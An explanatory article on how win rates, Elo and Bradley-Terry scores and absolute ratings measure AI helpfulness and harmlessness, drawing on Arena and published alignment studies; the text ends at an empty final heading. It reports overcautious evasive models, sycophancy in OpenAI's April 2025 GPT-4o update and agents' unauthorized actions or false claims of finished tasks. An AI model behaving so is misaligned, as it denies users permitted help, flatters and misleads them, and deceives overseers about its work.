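# Win rates and absolute ratings as measures of how helpful and harmless an AI assistant is

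## What are win rates, Elo scores and absolute ratings?

Win rates, Elo scores and absolute ratings measure how well an AI assistant answers its users. For win rates and Elo scores, a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, while for an absolute rating the judge marks a single answer against a scale or a list of criteria. Developers and researchers use both kinds of score especially to measure helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness is how far an answer does what the user asked for, correctly and in a usable form. Harmlessness is how far an answer avoids causing or assisting injury to the user or anyone else.

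Suppose a user asks for a strong home-made cleaner for bathroom mould. One assistant replies in a single line that equal parts of bleach and vinegar will work. Another recommends the same mixture, lists the steps and tells the user to wear gloves. Mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine, a poisonous gas. A judge who compares the answers will probably prefer the longer one, which is clearer and slightly more careful, so the second assistant wins. A judge who scores each answer separately from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good) might give the short answer a 1 and the long one a 2. If the judge uses a pass/fail safety label, both answers fail. A rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached, might give one point for usable steps, one for protective gear and three for a warning never to mix bleach with acids. The short answer would then score zero out of five and the long one two.

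The judge may be a person or a language model. A language-model judge receives the request, one or more answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict. People and models judge differently. Arena, a company that runs public leaderboards of AI models, reported in September 2026 that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins against an opponent, with a tie counted as half a win. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60%. Some tables leave ties out, which raises this model's win rate to 62.5%. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which launched the leaderboard of that name, left them out. Absolute ratings usually become an average or a harm rate, which is the share of a model's answers that the judge finds harmful on a stated set of prompts.

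The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a theory of comparison, the law of comparative judgment, in 1927. He assumed that the impression an object makes varies from one occasion to the next, so people will sometimes rank two similar objects one way and sometimes the other. From the share of people who put one above the other, he could estimate the distance between them without raters first having to agree on what a 5 means. Comparison has the same appeal for evaluating AI systems. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose it for *Chatbot Arena* because they could not hold a large crowd of volunteers to one consistent grading rubric. In a study of slanted language, *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) point out that a rater who assigns a number has to compare the text with an imagined baseline at each level of the scale. A rater who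 compares two texts can use one as the baseline for the other.

### From votes to strengths

A raw win rate depends on the opponents. A model that has met only weak rivals will have a high one, and two models that never met have no win rate against each other at all. To put many models on one list, statisticians use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor *i* a strength s_i, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

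P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s_i) gives 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i)), so the prediction depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the predictions, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A won 64 of 100 votes against model B, and its chance of winning each vote is p, the probability of that record is proportional to p^64 × (1 − p)^36, which is greatest at p = 0.64. The strength gap that yields 0.64 is the natural logarithm of 0.64/0.36, or about 0.575. With more models, the computer multiplies the terms for every pair and adjusts all the strengths together to maximize the product.

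This joint fit also predicts results for pairs that judges never compared. Suppose A beat B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beat C in 60 of 100. Each gap in strength is then about 0.405, so the gap between A and C is about 0.81, which the formula converts to a 69% chance that A beats C. The prediction holds only if the gaps add up in this way.

Leaderboards usually print strengths on the chess scale that Arpad Elo devised and that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. On that scale

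P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

where R is the Elo score. It is the Bradley-Terry formula in other units: one unit of s equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, and the gap of 0.575 in the example becomes 100 points. Arena also adds 1,000 to every score, and calls the whole rescaling "purely cosmetic".

If one assistant leads another by D Elo points, its odds of winning a comparison are 10^(D/400), and its expected win rate is those odds divided by the odds plus one.

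| Lead in Elo points | Odds | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10^0.055 = 1.14 to 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 10^0.25 = 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10^1 = 10 to 1 | 91% |

Leads at the top of a current leaderboard are small by this measure. On the Text Arena of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A seven-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 51%. Argon led Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eleventh place, by 22 points, so the formula predicts that users would prefer Flash, the cheaper model, in 47 out of 100 comparisons. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should win about 22% of comparisons with Carbon.

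### Why leaderboards gave up sequential Elo

In chess, officials do not refit every rating after each game. They update the two players who have just met:

new R_i = R_i + K × (S − P)

Here S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), P is the chance of winning the formula predicted, and K sets how much one game can change a rating. An upset changes the ratings a lot, while an expected win barely changes them.

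The order of the games affects Elo scores. If two models start at 1,000 points, with K at its common value of 32, and each wins once, the winner of the second game finishes about 3 points ahead. For example, if A wins first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B then gains 17.5 points for its win, slightly more than A did, because it beat a higher-rated model. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same two games gives both models the same score in either order.

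The case for giving recent games more weight is much weaker for language models than for chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announced that the academic group behind the leaderboard was dropping sequential Elo, gives two reasons: the group had every past vote on file, so it didn't need a method that works game by game, and most models stay the same after release. LMSYS had first tried to keep using sequential Elo by shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders, which steadied the ratings but left confidence intervals that were too wide.

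The batch fit added the assumption that a name on the list always refers to the same system. LMSYS had pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version scored about 50 points higher than the June one. LMSYS could not tell whether users preferred the older model or whether the users and the opponents had changed in the meantime.

Researchers disagree about how much switching from Elo to Bradley-Terry improved accuracy. Haak and Schaer simulated 1,000 texts with known scores and judges who made mistakes, and Bradley-Terry recovered the true order better than Elo in every set-up they tried. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) found mixed results on real votes, using 244,978 Chatbot Arena match-ups among 57 models. When one model beat a second and the second beat a third, Bradley-Terry kept that order in its final ranking in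 77% of cases and Elo in 68%. But Elo was better at predicting a held-back quarter of the votes from the rest, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90 against 0.82.

Daynauth and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the uneven number of match-ups per model. Some models had over 30,000 and others fewer than 1,000, and the fit overestimated models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. In its summary of the research, the University of Michigan (2025) warns that this unevenness can make a newer model look stronger than it should. Under its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena uses reweighting to correct for uneven sampling, though Daynauth and colleagues found that a weighted fit made almost no difference to their result.

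Elo's good results also depended on tuning. Its accuracy was the most sensitive to settings of the methods they tested, and the best value of K was below the usual 32. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found Elo the weakest of four sequential methods, by a median of 3.6 percentage points, when each method predicted every battle in three Arena datasets from the battles before it. So the firm argument for the batch fit is that it gives the same ratings from the same set of votes. In the study by Daynauth and colleagues, its rankings of the Arena models correlated at 0.94 with Elo's, so the two methods could still order closely ranked models differently.

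### Open arenas, fixed references and round-robins

Evaluators also have to decide which models meet, and three designs are in use.

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now simply Arena, is the best-known open arena. It began in spring 2023 with nine models, and Zheng and colleagues computed the first table from 4,700 votes. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of the models, "tie" or "both are bad". Only the last option judges the answers absolutely rather than against each other. An undecided visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals the models' names afterwards, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model's name or maker.

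By 22 November 2026, the Text Arena had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes and its rating has settled. It usually samples public models with equal probability, but samples new and leading models more often. Arena still computes scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* code, which the company made public in December 2025, computes a confidence interval for each score. Since November 2025, Arena has also shown the best and worst rank these intervals allow beside each model's rank.

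Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the rankings have included votes from people who came to chat with one model but whose session was turned into a battle between two. These voters can skip voting, but only votes for A or B count. Arena found that they favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if one of its maker's models had written the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit to account for each bias.

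Arena has also begun to score models without asking for a preference. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signals from sessions to rank systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One signal is an absolute rating that reflects failures per command. A language-model judge decides whether each command the system runs has failed. The Alignment Index, added in October 2026, covers failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

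A benchmark with a reference model is much cheaper to run. Every model answers the same fixed list of prompts, and a judge compares each answer with that of a single reference model (also called an anchor or baseline). A model's score is its win rate against the reference model. AlpacaEval popularized this design in 2023, using GPT-4 instead of human judges. MT-Bench, from the same year, also used GPT-4 but is best known for its absolute ratings, which score each answer from 1 to 10. Both benchmarks and their GPT-4 judge are now outdated. Arena-Hard, which researchers from the Chatbot Arena group presented in 2025, kept the single reference model but used harder prompts.

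In a round-robin, every model meets every other, so the scores don't depend on a single opponent. But this takes many more pairings: n(n − 1)/2 for a list of n models, compared with n − 1 when each is paired only with a reference model. For 11 models, that is 55 pairings instead of 10, and for the 427 on the Text Arena, it is 90,951 instead of 426. Round-robins therefore suit small, closed groups. Daynauth and colleagues studied one dataset that is close to a round-robin, SLAM, which has 11 models and 2,858 match-ups on questions from a particular field of work. Each model had between 501 and 529 match-ups. With match-ups spread this evenly, the choice of formula hardly mattered. All four ranking methods in the study predicted unseen results about equally well (F1 of 0.87 or 0.88), and the Bradley-Terry ranking correlated at 0.98 with a ranking by plain win rate, compared with 0.91 on the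 uneven Arena data.

Comparing only some of the pairs can still produce a ranking close to the true one. In Haak and Schaer's simulation, comparing every pair of 1,000 texts would have taken 499,500 comparisons. They ran 24 rounds, or 12,000 comparisons, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with the true one.

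## How have helpfulness and harmlessness been scored by comparison?

Separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness go back to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers started with a single score. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with two models at once and choose the more helpful and honest answer, then computed one Elo score per model from about 6,000 such choices. The scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and changed little between 13 billion and 52 billion.

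*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had helpfulness and harmlessness judged separately because the two often conflict. A model that helps with every request will help a user plan a bank robbery, and one that avoids every risk will leave ordinary users without an answer. The conflict also appeared in the paper's preference models, language models trained to predict which of two answers a person will choose. A model trained mainly on choices about helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting choices about harmlessness, and vice versa.

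### Two conversations, two scores

The judges were crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and on Upwork. For the helpfulness score, they asked the models for help with any text-only task. For the harmlessness score, they red-teamed the models, meaning they tried to provoke harmful answers. In both tasks, two models each wrote an answer at every turn, the worker chose one, and the conversation continued. Workers were told to choose the more harmful answer when red-teaming, so being chosen counts against a model. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

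The researchers threw out comparisons when workers were unsure which answer was better, which removed evidence that two models were close. They fitted the scores to the remaining choices by maximum likelihood.

Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that lying isn't helpful. The judgments were noisy. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

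Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were also very helpful. In a side test, crowdworkers preferred responses from one of the models trained for both to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, a lead of about 49 Elo points. The researchers warned that this test did not involve red-teaming and might not represent real tasks.

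### From preference-model scores to Elo

A preference model gives each answer a score that works like a Bradley-Terry strength, so a gap of 1 between two answers is worth about 174 Elo points. With a gap of 2, or about 347 Elo points, the higher-scoring answer should win 88% of comparisons. Developers can use this conversion to plot Elo scores throughout training without asking anyone to compare answers.

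When Bai and colleagues tested successive versions of a model, the preference model's scores, converted to Elo, implied much larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices did. One cause was that the preference model had scored a single answer at the end of a conversation written by other models, while in the crowdworkers' tests the two competing models wrote every turn. Running the preference model on the crowdworkers' conversations removed a good part of the discrepancy. Having it pick winners instead of averaging its scores made little difference.

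Another possible cause is that preference gaps may not be additive. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 98% chance of beating C, but the researchers expected the true figure to be lower. Elo scores from a preference model predict what people would choose, and here the predictions were too optimistic.

### When evasion counts as a loss

A model that replies "I can't answer that" to anything sensitive can be very hard to red-team, and it gets an excellent harmlessness score if judges look only at harm. Some of Anthropic's early models had moved in this direction and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

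*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) changed the instructions so that workers had to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless. The study introduced a training method that replaces human labels for harm with written principles. A model first criticizes and rewrites its own harmful answers. Another model then applies the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and the first model is trained further on those choices. Workers from Surge AI compared 24 versions of the models, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and another 8,135, evidently for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on written principles scored higher on harmlessness than those trained on human feedback.

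Both kinds of model trained with human feedback lost harmlessness points late in training, but probably for opposite reasons. The researchers think the helpfulness-only model became more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. They suspect the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness lost points because it became increasingly evasive.

Absolute ratings support this explanation. In an earlier study, red-teamers rated from 0 to 4 how far they had succeeded in getting a model to say something harmful. Anthropic's researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 red-team prompts. By this measure, the helpfulness-only model became more harmful during training, while the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness became steadily less harmful, even while its harmlessness Elo was falling.

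The gap in harmlessness Elo between these two kinds of model was also much smaller than in the earlier paper. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the new instructions, which would raise the first kind's scores and lower the second's. But they also replaced the Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers with workers from Surge AI, so comparing the two papers can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

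An invented example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose model A answers all 100 red-team prompts with "I can't answer that", while model B refuses 90 of them with an explanation and gives harmful help on the other 10. If judges look only at harm and split the 90 pairs of harmless answers evenly, A wins 55 comparisons and leads by 35 Elo points. If judges prefer the less evasive of two harmless answers, B wins 90 comparisons and leads by 382 points. In both cases, A's harm rate is zero and B's is 10%. The safer the two models are, the more often both answers will be harmless, and the more the score will depend on how judges are told to compare harmless answers.

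Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, saw a similar divergence within one experiment. They wanted to know whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list. They trained three models from the same starting point:

- The first learned only from another model's choices under the single principle.
- The second also learned from human choices about helpfulness.
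- The third learned from the same human choices, but its harmlessness training used the longer list of principles.

Crowdworkers were again told to prefer the less evasive answer when both were harmless. After 250 training steps, the model without helpfulness data scored as well on harmlessness as the model with the longer list. With further training it became less and less helpful, and its harmlessness score also fell. When the researchers asked what it would do to protect something essential to its survival, it replied that it was not designed to advise on such questions and that the user should consult human experts. The model that also had helpfulness data avoided this problem and came close to the model with the longer list on both scores.

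On the absolute ratings, all three models became less harmful during training, and the evasive one appeared to be the least harmful. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different notions of harmfulness and need not correlate. The absolute rating may itself favour evasive answers, and it is based on the judgments of red-teamers who may each have used the 0-to-4 scale differently. But it does not suggest that the model lost harmlessness points by doing more harm. The harmlessness Elo in these two studies measured harm when one answer was more harmful than the other, and willingness to engage with the user when neither was.

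### A gap of 22 points

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared two models that differed only in their written principles. The Standard model followed principles Anthropic had published for Claude, and the Public model followed principles the researchers had compiled from the proposals and votes of 1,002 US adults. Raters from Surge AI chatted with two models at a time and chose the answer they preferred. For harmlessness, they red-teamed the models. The raters made 500 comparisons for each pair among the two models and Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic product whose scores the researchers set to zero.

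| | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The second row of the original table has the label "Harmfulness", which would make the Standard model the more harmful one. The same numbers appear in the text as harmlessness scores, but with the conclusion that people find the Standard model "slightly more helpful", where "helpful" is apparently a slip for "harmless". The most plausible reading is that the Standard model scored better on harmlessness.

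The 22-point Elo difference may not be statistically significant, although Huang and colleagues call it "only just statistically significant". A 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 53%. For 500 independent comparisons between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, which is about 16 Elo points. A joint fit also uses both models' results against Claude Instant, which reduces the standard error of the gap to about 13 points. The gap would therefore need to be about 25 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

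The margins of ±8.9 in the table agree with this calculation if they are standard errors, because two such errors combine to 12.6. If they are 95% intervals, the difference would be clearly rather than barely significant. If several of the 500 comparisons came from the same conversation, they were not fully independent, and the true error is larger.

The study's abstract and conclusion describe the two models as equivalent in helpfulness and harmlessness. A safer claim is that the test was too small to tell them apart.

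The researchers noticed that the Standard model was more likely to refuse to discuss a harmful topic, while the Public model was more likely to argue against the harm. Instructing the raters to penalise evasiveness would therefore have favoured the Public model.

### Separate questions and a safety label

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) handled evasive answers differently, by having the workers who labelled its training data rank each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer beats a refusal on helpfulness but loses to it on harmlessness. Separating the two questions also made the workers agree with each other somewhat more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

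The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds to produce Beaver-v3. For the Elo scores, GPT-4 and human evaluators compared two models' answers to the same prompt, so every model was tested on the same prompts, unlike in Anthropic's live conversations. The researchers set Alpaca-7B's score to 1,000, and the table shows how many points higher Beaver-v3 scored, with the expected win rate in brackets.

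| Beaver-v3's lead in Elo points | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 245 (80%) | 364 (89%) |
| Harmlessness | 268 (82%) | 238 (80%) |

Dai and colleagues describe the two sets of judgments as almost consistent. Both strongly favour Beaver-v3, but the human scores imply odds of about 8 to 1 that an evaluator would find its answer more helpful, while GPT-4's scores imply about 4 to 1.

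"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" compared training methods by their win rates against Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4. Methods that gave harmlessness a fixed weight either improved one win rate at the expense of the other or improved both by less than Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training.

Human workers also labelled each answer on its own as safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. An Elo gap does not show these levels of harm.

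The harm rates also help explain the harmlessness Elo scores. If judges went only by the safety label and split pairs with the same label evenly, Beaver-v3's win rate would be 50% plus half the difference between the two harm rates, or about 75%. The Elo scores imply a win rate of 80% to 82%, so the judges were probably also distinguishing between answers with the same label, for example by preferring the less harmful of two harmful answers.

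### Where each study put zero

Anthropic's studies also set the zero point differently, so a model's harmlessness score in one study doesn't show how it would score in another. In the first of the 2022 papers, Bai and colleagues set zero at a 52-billion-parameter model trained to behave as if it had just read examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. *Constitutional AI* set it at the model that had finished the stage of criticizing and rewriting its own answers, and notes that only differences between scores are meaningful. Kundu and colleagues set it at a partly trained, helpfulness-only model. In a separate test, they had a preference model judge answers to 65 questions about traits such as a desire for power, with zero set at the canned reply "I can't help you with that."

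These five studies date from 2022 to 2024, so they show how the practice began but not whether developers still report helpfulness and harmlessness Elo scores in the system cards, or safety reports, that accompany new models in 2025 and 2026. Researchers still use the method. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate Bradley-Terry ratings for each judge and each group of models, with one reference rating fixed at zero, and warns against subtracting ratings from different arenas. The same caution applies to a single model's two scores. A helpfulness Elo of 100 and a harmlessness Elo of 50 do not mean that the model is more helpful than it is harmless, because each score is a lead over the reference model on a different question.

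## Why can a win rate not show whether either model is safe or useful?

Researchers have to choose a zero point for every table of Elo scores because the votes don't determine one. Only the differences between Bradley-Terry strengths matter, so adding a constant to every strength changes neither the predicted results nor the probability of the observed votes. Maximum likelihood compares sets of strengths only by that probability, so it can't determine the constant. Collecting more votes would reduce the error in each difference but wouldn't change this.

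If three models score 1,100, 1,050 and 1,000 points, scores of 600, 550 and 500 would fit the same votes equally well. If the developers replaced all three models with versions that were worse by the same amount, judges comparing the new versions with one another would produce the same table. Comparing the new versions with a reference model whose harm rate was measured separately can reveal the decline, but the absolute level of harm then comes from that separate measurement.

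Turning votes into a ranking doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a good answer. On Chatbot Arena, voters can record that neither answer is acceptable only by choosing "both are bad."

### The harm rates behind a win rate

The level is also missing from a raw win rate, before anyone fits a model to it. Let model A answer harmfully with probability a, and model B with probability b. A judge reads both answers to each prompt, prefers the harmless one if only one is harmful, and otherwise calls a tie. If h is the probability that both answers are harmful, there are three possible results:

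- B wins when only A's answer is harmful, with probability a − h.
- A wins when only B's answer is harmful, with probability b − h.
- The judge calls a tie in all other cases, with probability 1 − a − b + 2h.

With a tie counted as half a win, B's win rate is

(a − h) + (1 − a − b + 2h)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

The h cancels out, so the result depends only on the gap between the two models' harm rates, not on whether they fail on the same prompts.

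| A's harm rate | B's harm rate | B's win rate | B's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 50.5% | 3 |
| 60% | 59% | 50.5% | 3 |
| 53.1% | 2.5% | 75.3% | 194 |
| 100% | 49.4% | 75.3% | 194 |

The third row uses the harm rates that Dai and colleagues measured for Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3. A judge who followed this rule would have given Beaver-v3 the same win rate if half of its answers and all of Alpaca-7B's had been harmful.

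A lopsided win rate does rule out some harm rates. If B's win rate is w, then a − b = 2w − 1, so A's harm rate is at least 2w − 1 and B's is at most 2 − 2w. With a win rate of 90%, A must be harmful on at least 80% of the prompts and B on at most 20%. But showing in this way that B is harmful on at most 1% of prompts would require a win rate of at least 99.5%, which is possible only if A is harmful on at least 99% of them. Between two fairly safe models, the win rate stays close to 50% and puts almost no limit on either model's harm rate.

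These limits also depend on the judge calling a tie whenever both answers are harmless. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer in that case. In the earlier example of 100 red-team prompts, a model that gave harmful help on 10 of them won 90% of comparisons against a model that was never harmful. Applying the limits to that result would wrongly imply that the harmless model was harmful at least 80% of the time.

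Leaving out ties doesn't show how often each model answers harmfully either. If the two models fail independently, B's share of the remaining votes depends on the ratio of the models' odds of answering harmfully. B gets 67% of those votes when A's harm rate is 2% and B's is 1%, but also when the rates are 60% and 43%. Leaving out ties also makes the result depend on how much the failures overlap. If A fails wherever B does, B wins every remaining vote, whether the harm rates are 2% and 1% or 60% and 59%.

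The same arithmetic applies to usefulness. If a judge prefers the answer that solves the user's task and calls a tie when both or neither do, a model that solves 8% of tasks has a win rate of 53% against one that solves 2%. A model that solves 98% has the same win rate against one that solves 92%. Both models in the first pair are useless for most purposes, while both in the second may be good enough to rely on.

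When two answers both fail, real judges may still prefer the one that is better written or more detailed rather than call a tie. If neither model ever solves a task, but judges prefer the first model's answers four times out of five, the first model has a win rate of 80% and a lead of 241 Elo points. Similarly, on a test made up of prompts like the one about bathroom mould, the assistant that recommends gloves could win every comparison without ever giving safe advice.

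*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares models' Bradley-Terry ranks on clinical prompts with their absolute scores for harmlessness and accuracy. Some of the most preferred models had negative average scores on both and substantial rates of safety failure, and higher-ranked models did not consistently fail less often than lower-ranked ones. Not every model faced the same mix of cases, which weakens comparisons of their failure rates but matters less for the finding that a model can rank near the top and still fail often.

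### How voters treat refusals

The formula assumes a judge who prefers harmless answers. Voters on a public leaderboard aren't told to prefer them, and how they vote on refusals suggests that many reward something other than harmlessness.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with a single prompt and two answers. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a language model on them to classify the rest. The model was 88% accurate on a test set. He separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as having no access to the current gold price. A third category covered answers that included an ethical disclaimer but still attempted the task. Pasch counted only outright wins in his win rates, so the last column of the table shows them recalculated with each tie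 as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won outright 4% of the time and a technical refusal 13%. Both models received the same prompt, so harder prompts alone don't explain why refusals won so rarely.

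Some of these losses were probably deserved. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as violence and illegal activity, did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Many of those prompts asked for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games, and a model that refuses them is less helpful without being much safer. But refusals of flagged prompts did only slightly better with voters, winning 11% of the time and losing 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged prompts.

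Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, perhaps because longer refusals contain reasons and alternatives. A developer could therefore improve a model's rank partly by making its refusals fuller and partly by making it refuse less often.

The penalty is large enough to matter at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose a model starts to refuse another 5% of prompts on ethical grounds, and its win rate on those prompts drops from 51.5% to 28.5%. Its overall win rate falls by 1.15 percentage points, or about 8 Elo points. That is slightly more than the gap between the first two models on the Text Arena in November 2026. The loss would be somewhat smaller, but not zero, if every refusal were justified.

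Pasch did not check whether the winning answers were harmful. A flagged prompt can have a safe answer, and it is sensible for a voter to prefer that answer to a refusal. His results therefore show that refusing lowers a model's win rate, but not how often voters choose harmful answers. The data also come from older models and from people who chose to visit the site.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied how the refusal penalty affects competition between models. They used votes from the same leaderboard to estimate how users trade off the quality of an answer against the risk of a refusal. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, so lower-quality open models could compete for risky prompts by answering them.

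What people do after a refusal varies more than how they vote. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to test whether people stop chatting when a model refuses. He points out that Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment. His own method uses the randomness in models' responses. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a near-identical one, so he could compare what users did next. He examined 15 models, some on more than one set of conversations, and 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. He found no clear effect in the other six.

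One of those six had a positive estimate, meaning that more users seemed to continue after GPT-3.5 refused them. Kireyev traced this to users retrying the request the model had just refused. A developer who treated more messages as a sign of satisfaction would have counted these retries in the model's favour.

### Approval of compliance

Votes don't record people's reasons, so experiments in which researchers control the answers are useful. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate 3,840 answers on seven-point scales. Each participant received a neutral question and a motive for asking it. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. The chatbot then answered in full, gave only general information (which the researchers call partial compliance),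 suggested something related, refused with an explanation, or refused outright.

People preferred full answers whatever their assigned motive. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 5.5 out of 7 for a full answer, 4.1 for partial compliance and 2.1 for an outright refusal. They also rated how ethically appropriate each answer was, taking their assigned motive into account. Even participants with a malicious motive rated full answers as more appropriate than outright refusals, at about 5.8 on average compared with 4.1. These two averages come from combining the coefficients in the published regressions.

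The experiment shows that approval depends heavily on whether the chatbot complied, and hardly at all on why the user asked. It isn't evidence that people like harmful answers, because the researchers had screened every answer to make sure it was harmless, the questions were mild, and nobody could verify that participants stayed in character. The ratings were absolute, so a fixed-scale score can also fail to measure safety if raters are scoring their own satisfaction.

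Honesty can also lower a model's win rate. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones (hallucinations), and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal improved satisfaction with it, but average satisfaction across all answers stayed slightly below that of a group that received no refusals. If votes follow satisfaction, a made-up answer will beat an honest refusal. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a general pattern in which evaluation by preference favours perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrains factual correctness, honesty and safety.

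### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Users had preferred the new version in tests, but it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

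A second, longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users while the rest kept the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. The results suggested that users liked the new version. Results on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour, also looked good.

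Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the numbers were favourable. OpenAI released the update and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before the launch, so it had no harm rate to compare with users' approval. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model during training, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI therefore used user approval in both training and testing the model.

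The missing zero point explains only part of this failure, because the thumbs-up rate was also misleading, even though it is an absolute score rather than a comparison. Users were judging whether they liked an answer, and people may very much like an answer that endorses their impulsive plan. OpenAI has not said how large the preference for the new version was, but a larger one would not have been more reassuring. The company has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

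### Twenty-seven private variants

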